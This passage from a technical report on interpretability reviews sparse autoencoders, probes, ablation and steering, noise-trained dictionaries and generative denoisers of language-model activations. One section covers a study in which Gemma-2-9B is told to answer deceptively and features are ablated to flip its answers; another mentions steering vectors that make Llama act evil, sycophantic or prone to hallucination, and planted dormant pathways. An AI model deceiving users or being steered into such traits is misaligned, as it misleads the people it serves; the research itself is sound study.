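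The example also shows that ablation and steering can give different results. Ablating this feature on variable 8's inputs did nothing, but when Bal gave the feature a negative value by hand, variable 8's output rose 310 times as much as the others changed on average. The direction can therefore be used to control variable 8's output, even though the encoder's values are useless for detecting the variable. A feature includes both a direction and a rule for when it is active, and an experiment can confirm one without the other.

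Bal then ran a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 topics as concepts, such as sports and branches of science. Each topic had eight prompts about it and eight without it, and Bal took the difference between the average activations on the two sets as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a match above 0.5, a lower threshold than in the toy network, and one of those seven matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to establish how often matches are inert in real models. A single feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some matches may reflect poor estimates of the concepts' directions.

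### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the information a probe can decode from a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the information the model uses. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

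They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used the average size of the derivative of the model's preference for "True" with respect to the feature's value. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common. This is about nine times what chance would give, but still a small minority. The researchers then ablated groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

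| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and typical value together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest derivative | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading more than three times as far as ablating the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Damage to a probe is therefore a poor measure of damage to the model's computation, which is another reason not to treat TPP as evidence that the model uses a feature. The derivative alone was an equally poor guide. It measures the response to a tiny change, whereas ablation removes a feature's whole contribution, and some features with large derivatives are seldom active.

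A probe can still help find features that affect the model's behaviour. A learned mask selected the most effective group of features, based on each feature's usual value as well as its alignment with the probe. Removing the entire probe direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction itself affects behaviour.

Ablating 54 of the features high in both rankings flipped 27% of answers, and ablating 96 flipped 31%. Ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed from "False" to "True". The model's accuracy did not improve, so the ablated features influence the choice of "True", but removing them does not make the model honest.

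The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%. The study covers one model, one layer and one SAE, so the size of the gap may differ in others.

### Three ways an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change the output through a *dormant pathway*, which the model does not use on ordinary inputs. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023 for swaps along a single direction. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, a and b. The number a is +1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the later layers do not use a. The output equals b, which is 0 on every real input.

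This network does not carry the concept to its output, but swapping values along the direction (1, 1)/√2 makes that direction appear to do so. An input with the concept has the activation (1, 0) and a value of 1/√2 along this direction. An input without it has the activation (−1, 0) and a value of −1/√2. Giving the second input the first one's value adds (1, 1) to its activation, which becomes (0, 1), and its output rises from 0 to 1. The reverse swap lowers the first input's output from 0 to −1.

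The researcher can expose the illusion by swapping the two numbers separately. Neither swap has any effect, because the model doesn't use a, and b is 0 on both inputs. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations discourages it from including a component along b, since that would add error. The risk of this illusion is greater for directions that a researcher has optimised to change the output.

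Ablation and steering can also push the activation off the manifold, into regions that real inputs never reach. How the later layers respond there is poor evidence of what they normally compute. Suppose two features have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and both have the value 5. Together they contribute (6, 0), because their second components cancel. Ablating the second feature leaves (3, 4), so the later layers receive a second component of 4 instead of 0.

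Delisle and Tan found evidence of this effect in four language models. For each of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage, they split its contribution into a part along the activations' dominant direction and a part perpendicular to that direction. Removing only the perpendicular part caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did. We would expect this if the features' perpendicular parts normally cancel.

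Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing a feature's value with a value it takes on other inputs, rather than with zero. They can also check how far an intervention moves the activation. Tiwari and colleagues report that ablating the features high in both rankings removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and that the model still always answered "True" or "False". Researchers can also use a denoiser to bring a steered activation back towards the data.

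A third problem is that massive activations distort rankings of which features matter most. Massive activations are very large values in a few coordinates, mainly at a few token positions where attention often concentrates. In many models, they produce the dominant direction that each training run reconstructs from a different set of features.

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, between 38 and 106 features together reconstructed the dominant direction. They made up about 1% of the active dictionary but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage. In the most affected models they filled the top of the ranking, which is why so few of the top 50 features recurred in a second run. Removing the dominant direction before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, raised the proportion of the top 50 with a match in a second run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

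The grammar swap shows that the original ranking can be badly misleading. When Delisle and Tan chose features from the ordinary top 50, none of their swaps passed the test in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out features aligned with the dominant direction and took the next most important ones, the success rate rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In GPT-2, ablating a feature from the original top 50 increased the prediction loss about seven times as much as ablating one of the replacements. The features whose ablation did the most damage were therefore less useful for controlling grammar. The model may well need the dominant direction, but the features that add up to it are not separate variables.

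In GPT-2, a penalty on the sum of feature values also raised the proportion of top features with a match, from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Poole and colleagues calculated that suitable noise on the feature values adds the same kind of penalty, so such noise should make the top features more reproducible, although Delisle and Tan did not test this. Their penalty experiment also did not include the grammar swap, so it is unclear whether the more reproducible features would have passed that test.

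### Features from networks with random weights

If interpretable features reflected learned computation, they should be rare in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations from five versions of each model:

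- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings, the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared

A larger language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. For the largest network studied, it performed similarly on the versions with random weights and the trained version, but near chance on the control. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for smaller networks.

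A random network can preserve structure from its input. If a token's vector is a sparse weighted sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the feature directions but leaves the sparse weights z the same. An SAE can recover this sum even though W is untrained. The resulting features are data artefacts in the sense used in this report.

The features of trained and random models did differ, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models tended to stay specific to one or a few. For example, one feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people. The result from Heap and colleagues shows that a high average interpretability score is not enough to identify learned computation.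 They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

A causal test needs a task that the model performs and a prediction about how its performance should change. Ablating a feature and checking whether the output changes is not enough. In a network with random weights, nearly every direction has some influence on the output, so ablating almost any feature would change it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) introduced stricter baselines that keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE instead. One fixes the feature directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder's weights and trains the directions and thresholds. A third, called *soft-frozen*, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

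The soft-frozen SAEs were almost as interpretable as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. In a test that decoded concepts from a single feature, an SAE with fixed random directions and an ordinary one both scored 0.70. The differences were clearer on RAVEL, which uses the model's answers: ordinary SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, those with fixed directions 0.57–0.62, and one with a fixed encoder 0.63. Leaving the activation unchanged scores 0.5, so the ordinary SAEs gained 0.22–0.24 over that baseline, while those with fixed directions or a fixed encoder gained 0.07–0.13.

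The soft-frozen SAEs matched or beat ordinary ones on RAVEL, with scores up to 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that causal editing cannot distinguish learned features from random ones, but the soft-frozen directions are far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction lets a feature turn by about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The fully fixed versions are a better test of what chance can achieve. In those, a mask that selects from 73,728 features can make some successful edits even though every direction is random, so a RAVEL score for a noise-trained dictionary should be reported with the same baseline.

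## What happened when sparse dictionaries were trained with noise?

Researchers who trained sparse dictionaries with noise have mostly checked whether the features became less redundant or more robust. They have rarely changed a feature and run the model's later layers on the result. They also corrupted different things, and some never trained the dictionary to remove the corruption.

Researchers trained feature-learning models with noise before they applied the method to language models. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) describes an image autoencoder with 128 filters that learned no recognisable features from clean images. It learned meaningful features when the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also did so at 1.0, but training became unstable after about 120 passes through the data. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bricken and colleagues,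 noise changed which features the autoencoder learned. But this autoencoder learned directly from images, so there was no second network whose variables its features could match.

### Dropout on the activation

Pan, Wang and Lei (2025), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained SAEs to repair damaged activations from two small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, to reduce redundancy among the features. They report that only 85% of the features in a standard SAE are unique and that, for example, two features both respond to words ending in "ing". Such duplicates take up space in the dictionary that could hold other features.

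Their SAE keeps only the k largest feature values. During training they applied dropout to the activation h, setting randomly chosen coordinates to zero, and asked for the clean activation back. If h̃ is the damaged activation and ĥ(·) is the SAE's reconstruction, the loss is

‖h − ĥ(h)‖² + αL_aux + β‖h − ĥ(h̃)‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, L_aux is an auxiliary loss, and the last term is a denoising objective weighted by β. The noise is dropout rather than Gaussian, so the formula that links the correction to the score does not apply.

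Dropout should have its own bias, towards features that are spread over many coordinates, whether or not the model uses them. If it removes each coordinate with probability 0.1, a feature that lies along a single coordinate vanishes one time in ten. If a feature is spread evenly over 512 coordinates and nothing else is active, its match with the encoder varies by only about 1.5%.

Pan and colleagues compared the dictionaries on three measures of diversity:

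- *Feature coverage* is the fraction of directions in a separate bank of features that have a close match in the dictionary.
- *Semantic volume* is the logarithm of a determinant computed from embeddings of the features' text descriptions. It is larger when the descriptions differ more.
- *Effective rank* is exp(−Σσᵢ log σᵢ), where the σᵢ are singular values scaled to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

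Dropout raised all three and also improved reconstruction. The evidence on interpretability is less clear, because the poster reports that interpretability scores did not get worse, while the abstract describes the features as more interpretable.

Features can be diverse without being variables that the model uses. In the animal-drawing network, a dictionary with a thousand different animals would have a large semantic volume, although the later layers compute with fifty attributes. The interpretability score cannot show whether the model uses a feature either, because it depends only on when the feature is active. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a published SAE among its features, the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score, which depends on the model's answers, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Pan and colleagues' poster reports no ablation, steering or swap.

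### Feature absorption

Another group used noise to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific feature is active instead of a general feature in some of the cases the general feature should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction b and "snake" along a perpendicular direction a, both of length 1. The word "snake" then produces the activation a + b. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this activation, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the snake feature instead has the direction (a + b)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "snake", although it is active for other words that begin with S.

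The merged feature reconstructs the activation without error because "snake" never occurs without its first letter. If a and b could occur separately, the dictionary would still need a way to represent a alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption is often partial, with the general feature staying weakly active and the specific one supplying the rest.

The absorption test uses a probe to find the direction p that encodes a word's first letter, then identifies the SAE's main features for that letter. An input counts as absorption if the main features contribute less than the activation's full component along p, and other features contribute at least a set fraction of that component.

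This test treats the probe's direction as a true feature of the model but does not check whether later layers use it. If they do use the first letter of "snake", absorption would make an ablation misleading: ablating the "starts with S" feature would change nothing, because the feature is off on "snake", even though its direction affects the output. If later layers only look up facts about snakes, the merged feature may describe their computation better. Less absorption therefore makes features more causally faithful only if the model uses the general "starts with S" variable.

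### Training on damaged text

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption by randomly replacing tokens in the text with "...", each with probability 0.3. They ran the language model on the altered text and used the resulting activations as both the SAE's input and its reconstruction target.

The masking changes only the distribution of activations that the SAE learns from. A function that returned its input unchanged would have no reconstruction error, so the SAE is not trained to correct its input towards clean data. The objective is therefore not denoising, and the theorems about denoisers do not cover it.

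The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 500 million tokens, using activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs used a Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the features that only the larger ones contain, so a general feature is less likely to have gaps where a more specific feature fires instead.

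The table gives their scores without and with masking. Higher is better in every column, including absorption.

| Model | Active features | Absorption | Sparse probing | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 73.5 → 75.6 | 10.2 → 12.4 | 19.8 → 20.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 18.2 → 19.0 | 25.8 → 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 27.0 → 26.5 | 20.1 → 27.6 |
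| Pythia-160M | 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 30.2 → 29.8 | 8.4 → 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 22.8 → 21.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 73.3 → 77.3 | 3.3 → 2.9 | 23.0 → 30.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 74.7 → 74.2 | 7.2 → 7.3 | 31.3 → 30.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 75.7 → 75.4 | 17.6 → 16.0 | 28.5 → 32.8 |

The most convincing result is that masking reduced absorption in both models when few features (20 or 40) were active. In Pythia with 20 active features, the absorption score, where higher means less absorption, also rose steadily with the amount of masking, from 86.1 with none to 87.4, 88.5 and 89.6 at masking probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Masking at 0.5 lowered the explained variance from 72.2% to 69.5%. In Gemma with 80 or 160 active features, masking made absorption slightly worse.

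The reason masking helps on this test is not obvious. Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that it breaks up patterns of features that occur together, but replacing a whole token removes "snake" and its first letter at once, so the remaining text still never contains one without the other. Masking does change the context of the surviving words, which could make features for a word in a particular context less useful and so leave more room for general ones. The experiments do not test this explanation.

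The other measures improved in only some settings, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. TPP and sparse probing, which decodes concepts from a few features, each improved in four of the eight settings and got worse in the other four. SCR improved in five, by as much as 11.8 points.

Each setting has only one score, with no error bars or repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which changes are real. Chanin's experiments suggest that scores like these can depend heavily on the training run. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. On SCR with ten features ablated, and on TPP with 10, 20 or 100, a different variant scored best with each of the three random seeds. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so its variation between runs is unknown.

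Masking also improved probes trained on SAE features when they were tested on data unlike their training data. Across eight such datasets, their average score rose by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, which is evidence of more robust decoding. Probes trained directly on the activations still did better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe TPP as a measure of causal utility, but it scores probes, not the model's output. They did not report RAVEL results, although SAEBench provides RAVEL for Gemma-2-2B.

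### Noise on the feature values

Some researchers leave the activation clean and add noise inside the SAE. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the feature values, then applies tanh to limit their size. Noise of one standard deviation has little effect on a value of 4, since tanh(3) is already 0.995, but a large effect on a value of 0.5. Training should therefore push the values after tanh towards zero or one. Without the noise, the SAE could lower its sparsity penalty by making all its values tiny and its feature directions very long.

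The post compares two runs of this design with two runs of an ordinary SAE on GPT-2. Replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction had about the same effect on prediction loss for both designs, including in a layer where the two had similar sparsity. The noisy design had a slightly higher reconstruction error and took longer to train. The comparison does not test individual features, and it does not isolate the effect of noise because the noisy design also differed from the ordinary SAE in its tanh function and in the lengths of its feature directions.

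*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) studied noise on feature values more systematically. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each feature. The SAE samples the feature's value from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, then keeps the k largest values. A penalty pulls each distribution towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Baker and Li expected the noise to limit how much information one feature could carry, so that features with nearly the same meaning would merge into more general ones.

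Baker and Li first found that public implementations fix σⱼ at 1 and never sample, so these SAEs contain no noise. The penalty then reduces to ½‖μ‖², an ordinary penalty on the squared feature values. After matching five implementation details, such as the initial weights, they could detect no difference between this SAE and a standard one with the same penalty.

Turning on sampling made reconstruction much worse. Each configuration was trained 13 times on a one-layer language model, using 2,048 features with 256 active at a time. The standard SAE explained 90.0% of the variance, and the noisy one explained 32.9%. Removing the penalty raised this only to 35.1%, so the noise caused nearly all of the drop.

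The noise harmed the SAE by changing which features it selected. In a trained SAE without noise, the typical gap between the 256th and 257th largest values was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the design allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When one noisy SAE was run twice on the same tokens, the number of features selected both times divided by the number selected at least once averaged 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random selection. Poole and colleagues had shown that independent noise on feature values acts as a simple penalty when the decoder is linear, but their calculation does not include a selection step after the noise.

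Selection was more stable when each feature had a learned threshold than when the number of active features was fixed. Even so, this SAE explained 78% of the variance with the weakest noise, compared with 92% without noise. With stronger noise, it also missed its sparsity target. Baker and Li tested one small model, and their SAEs used more active features than most, which may have put more features close to the cutoff. In this limited test, they found no sign that noise made the dictionary's features more general.

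*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a gate, so the noise does not determine which features are used. The gate multiplies each sampled value zⱼ by 1 − σⱼ before it reaches the decoder. An unneeded feature can have σⱼ close to 1, which reduces its contribution to almost nothing, while a needed feature can have σⱼ close to 0, which leaves its value nearly intact.

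Lu and colleagues prove that, for data on several manifolds, the best solutions of this objective recover the manifold structure and can use different features on different manifolds. They also report sparser representations of language-model activations with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Like Leban's theorem about dimension, their theorem depends only on the data, not on the readout. It also allows nonlinear decoders, in which a feature may have no fixed direction to ablate or steer along.

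### Could the same gains come without noise?

None of these experiments adds Gaussian noise to a language model's activations and trains the dictionary to recover the clean ones, which is the setting the theory describes best. The dropout experiment, which comes closest, supports the claim that a denoising objective can make a dictionary more diverse, but the improvement may not come from what a denoiser learns about the score.

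Methods without noise can have similar effects. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the Matryoshka design alone substantially reduces absorption in Gemma-2-2B compared with other SAE designs. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for redundant feature values across different inputs, to reduce absorption and the splitting of one concept into several features. It also describes an earlier method, OrtSAE, that penalises features for having similar directions. Masking seems to add something to the Matryoshka design, since Narayanaswamy and colleagues were already using that design. But in their results, doubling the number of active features from 20 to 40 without masking improved the absorption score more (by 5.5 points in Pythia and 6.6 in Gemma) than masking with 20 active features did (2.4 and 3.8).

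A penalty on squared values can also make a dictionary use its features more evenly, even without noise. In Baker and Li's standard SAE, 75% of the features were active less than a tenth as often as they would have been if all were used equally. With the penalty, almost none were this rarely active, but the explained variance fell from 90.0% to 84.6%. The features did not necessarily become more distinct, because the penalty, like dropout on the feature values, favours redundant copies, which could partly explain the more even use.

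The comparison between noise and penalties goes back to *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011), which trained autoencoders with a penalty on the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian and matched or exceeded the results of denoising autoencoders on a range of datasets. For a ReLU encoder, this penalty is the sum of ‖uⱼ‖² over the active features, where uⱼ is the encoder row of feature j. If the SAE always keeps k features, the penalty cannot make it sparser, but it can still make the encoder less sensitive to changes in its input. A fair test of dropout would compare it with both such a penalty and ordinary training, because a gain over ordinary training alone could come from reduced sensitivity.

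The larger gap is in the causal evidence, because none of the experiments described here ablates, steers or swaps a single feature of a noise-trained dictionary and then measures the language model's output. Baker and Li scored one pair of SAEs on SCR and TPP, but the variational SAE had a fixed variance and therefore no noise. After they reduced the standard dictionary to the same number of working features, the variational SAE scored higher on SCR (0.102 to 0.020) and the standard one scored higher on TPP (0.191 to 0.106), so which SAE looks better depends on the measure.

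Tests that do involve the network's output also need several training runs. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared the steering effects of 15 dictionaries trained on a network for astronomical data, using interventions of the same size. The variation between random seeds was larger than the effect being measured, and reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries steered well. Showing that noise makes features more causally faithful would therefore require several dictionaries trained with noise and several trained without it.

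## Do large denoisers of activations contain the model's own variables?

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models to remove Gaussian noise from one billion activations of the Llama language models. They used no sparsity penalty and did not require an activation to be a weighted sum of features. They call the result a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). A GLP comes much closer to meeting the conditions of the denoising theorems than any noise-trained dictionary does. If learning the density of activations were enough to find a model's variables, a GLP would be a good place to look for them.

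### How the GLP works

The activations come from the middle layer of Llama 1B or Llama 8B while the model processes web text. The GLP treats each token's activation separately, without its neighbours. Luo and colleagues first rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, then mix the activation h with a vector ε of independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1:

h_t = (1 − t)h + tε

Training draws t at random between 0 and 1. As t rises, h_t moves in a straight line from the activation to pure noise, with velocity ε − h. The GLP takes h_t and t and returns a predicted velocity v, with the loss

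‖v(h_t, t) − (ε − h)‖²

This method, flow matching, is another form of denoising. Because h_t − h = t(ε − h), a predicted velocity v gives the estimate h_t − tv of the clean activation. The loss is that estimate's squared error divided by t². Dividing h_t by 1 − t gives h plus noise of standard deviation s = t/(1 − t), which is about 0.11 at t = 0.1 and 1 at t = 0.5. The best possible GLP would therefore give the score of the smoothed density at every noise level. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps until t reaches 0.

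The network is a stack of up to 24 blocks, similar to the blocks of neurons (MLPs) in Llama itself but without attention. Each block takes a vector z and computes hidden units of the form

φᵢ(z) = SiLU(aᵢ·z) × (bᵢ·z)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are learned vectors and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The noise level t rescales the input to the SiLU. Luo and colleagues call these hidden units *meta-neurons*. They read them by adding some noise to an activation, running the GLP once and recording the values. The largest GLP for Llama 1B has 196,608 meta-neurons and 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model it describes.

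A researcher can subtract a dictionary feature's contribution from the activation because the feature has a fixed direction. But a meta-neuron in an early block affects the output only through the later blocks, so its effect on the activation depends on the other units.

For Llama 1B, the loss follows 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169), where C is the computation used in training. Using 60 times as much computation halves the gap between the loss and 0.52, the estimated loss of a perfect denoiser. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, a perfect denoiser's loss would be π/2, or about 1.57, so the activations have a lot of structure for a denoiser to learn.

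Luo and colleagues compared generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. For Llama 1B, the distance to real activations was 0.53 for the largest GLP and 1.99 for SAE reconstructions, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. This is a weak test of whether the GLP contains the model's own variables, because the artificial activations of Finlayson and colleagues also matched the real mean and covariance but lacked the barriers that real activations have between them.

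A second check does involve the later layers. The researchers mixed each activation of Llama 8B with noise at t = 0.5, denoised it in 20 steps and put it back into the model. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 with an SAE's reconstruction. The comparison is uneven, since the SAE has to rebuild the activation from a few features, whereas the GLP starts from a noisy copy of the whole vector and would barely raise the loss if the noise were weak enough. The result shows that the later layers can use the GLP's output but, like any test of a whole reconstruction, it doesn't isolate a variable.

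### What a single meta-neuron can decode

The main evidence about meta-neurons comes from probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. For each task, Luo and colleagues shortlisted 512 units, fitted a separate probe to each, picked the best on validation data and scored it on new examples. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. They also trained probes on all the units together.

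| Representation | Llama 1B, one unit | Llama 1B, all units | Llama 8B, one unit | Llama 8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Layer output | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama's MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With one unit, the GLP clearly scores highest. With all units, it only matches the raw activations, as expected, since its only inputs are the activation and random noise, so it cannot add information about the text. Instead, it concentrates information in single units. Having more units to choose from doesn't explain the advantage, since the GLP for Llama 8B has fewer units than the SAE. The architecture alone doesn't explain it either, because single-unit scores kept rising with more training compute.

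A unit could concentrate information by collecting a variable that the layer spreads over many coordinates, or by computing a combination that Llama never computes. The colour and shape example shows how easily the second could happen. Suppose a·z is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and b·z is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so the meta-neuron is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two objects. It therefore decodes "red square or blue circle" perfectly, which no weighted sum of colour and shape can do, even if the later layers only use colour and shape separately.

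The best single unit of Llama 1B's GLP also scored higher (0.84) than the best raw unit of Llama 8B (0.82). Luo and colleagues find this encouraging because a GLP could be an alternative to a larger language model. But a high score is weaker evidence about Llama's own processing when the GLP adds more processing of its own.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on two sizes of ESM-2, a model that predicts amino acids in proteins. In the smaller version, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts. A weighted sum of all the SAE's features typically explained 76% of the variance in each winning meta-neuron, and a probe that used up to 20 SAE features matched the meta-neuron on 94 of the 104 concepts. The larger version gave similar results. The two methods therefore seem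 to hold nearly the same information about these concepts, but a meta-neuron concentrates in one unit what the SAE spreads across several features. That makes meta-neurons convenient for reading concepts, though ESM-2 itself may compute with variables that resemble the meta-neurons, the SAE features, or neither.

The texts that activate a meta-neuron most strongly also show that some units fit their labels only loosely. The best unit for baseball had an AUC of 0.99, and its top texts were about baseball. The best unit for logical contradiction between two sentences had an AUC of 0.74, and its top texts contained phrases of contrast, such as "Not so much". For entailment, where one sentence follows from another, the project page for *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* lists texts that define or describe something, including a diet, a soil treatment and a fan site. The contradiction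 and entailment units may respond to a style of writing that tends to accompany the concept in the test data.

### Repairing steered activations

Strong steering often makes a model's text repetitive or incoherent, possibly because the edited activation no longer resembles a real one. After adding the steering vector, Luo and colleagues repair the activation by mixing it with noise at t = 0.5 and using the GLP to denoise it in 20 steps, before passing it to Llama's next layer. The noise masks small unnatural details, and the GLP replaces them with plausible ones. A larger t gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit.

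For Gaussian data, one can calculate how much of an edit survives. Along a direction in which the activations have standard deviation σ, noising to t = 0.5 and denoising exactly multiplies the edit by

σ / √(σ² + 1)

In the earlier example of a narrow band, the correction keeps 71% of an edit along the band (σ = 1) and 1% of an edit across it (σ = 0.01). This helps if the later layers respond badly to unusual positions across the band, but not if they compute with that position.

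Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen SAE features and had another language model grade the text for fluency and the presence of the intended concept. At equal fluency, the correction made the text express the concept more strongly. They found the same for steering vectors that make the model act evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With the "evil" vector, a corrected edit of strength 3 produced text as fluent as an uncorrected edit of strength 2 did. In tests on sentiment, the benefit grew with the computation used to train the GLP, and was largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

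These results are good evidence that unrealistic activations cause some steering failures, and that knowledge of the density can reduce these failures. They are not evidence about meta-neurons, because the steering directions came from SAEs or from contrasts between sets of examples, and the GLP only corrected the activations after steering.

The correction can also change the output by itself. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran their protein-editing procedure with no steering vector, adding the GLP correction raised the proteins' hydrophobicity (their tendency to repel water) by about 1.8 standard deviations. They attribute this to a pull towards the composition the GLP treats as typical. To remove this bias, they compared steering up with steering down. At a moderate strength, the two differed by 0.2 standard deviations without the correction and 3.5 with it, so the correction made steering more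 effective. But when they ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the activations were no more typical than those of proteins edited without the correction.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, and that this shift is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. Even when an activation is realistic, that does not rule out the dormant pathways described earlier.

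Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting dormant pathways in four language models. On a pronoun task, they tried to identify which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway by measuring how far each activation was from nearby real ones. The AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance, because these interventions tended to produce activations closer to real ones than the other successful interventions did. The experiment did not include a GLP, but a GLP's correction also depends only on the activation at the edited layer. The problem may be rare in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range, although this check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its range.

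### Must a good model of activations contain whatever shaped them?

A defender of the GLP could reply that Llama's activations depend on the topic, the grammar and everything else Llama has computed about the text. A network that predicts the activations well enough has to account for these variables, and the easiest way to do that may be to represent them. On this view, the gap between what helps a GLP model the density of activations and what Llama uses should close as GLPs improve.

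The reply has some causal support. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the manifold of a model's activations with a manifold formed by its output probabilities, and finds that they correspond on four tasks. It then intervenes in both directions. The first intervention moves an activation along its manifold and checks whether the outputs follow the output manifold. The second searches for activations that produce a chosen path of outputs, and checks whether those activations stay near the natural manifold. The second matters more for the reply because it searches for activations that produce the chosen outputs, rather than for realistic activations. A close match would therefore mean that the shape of the density carries information about the readout.

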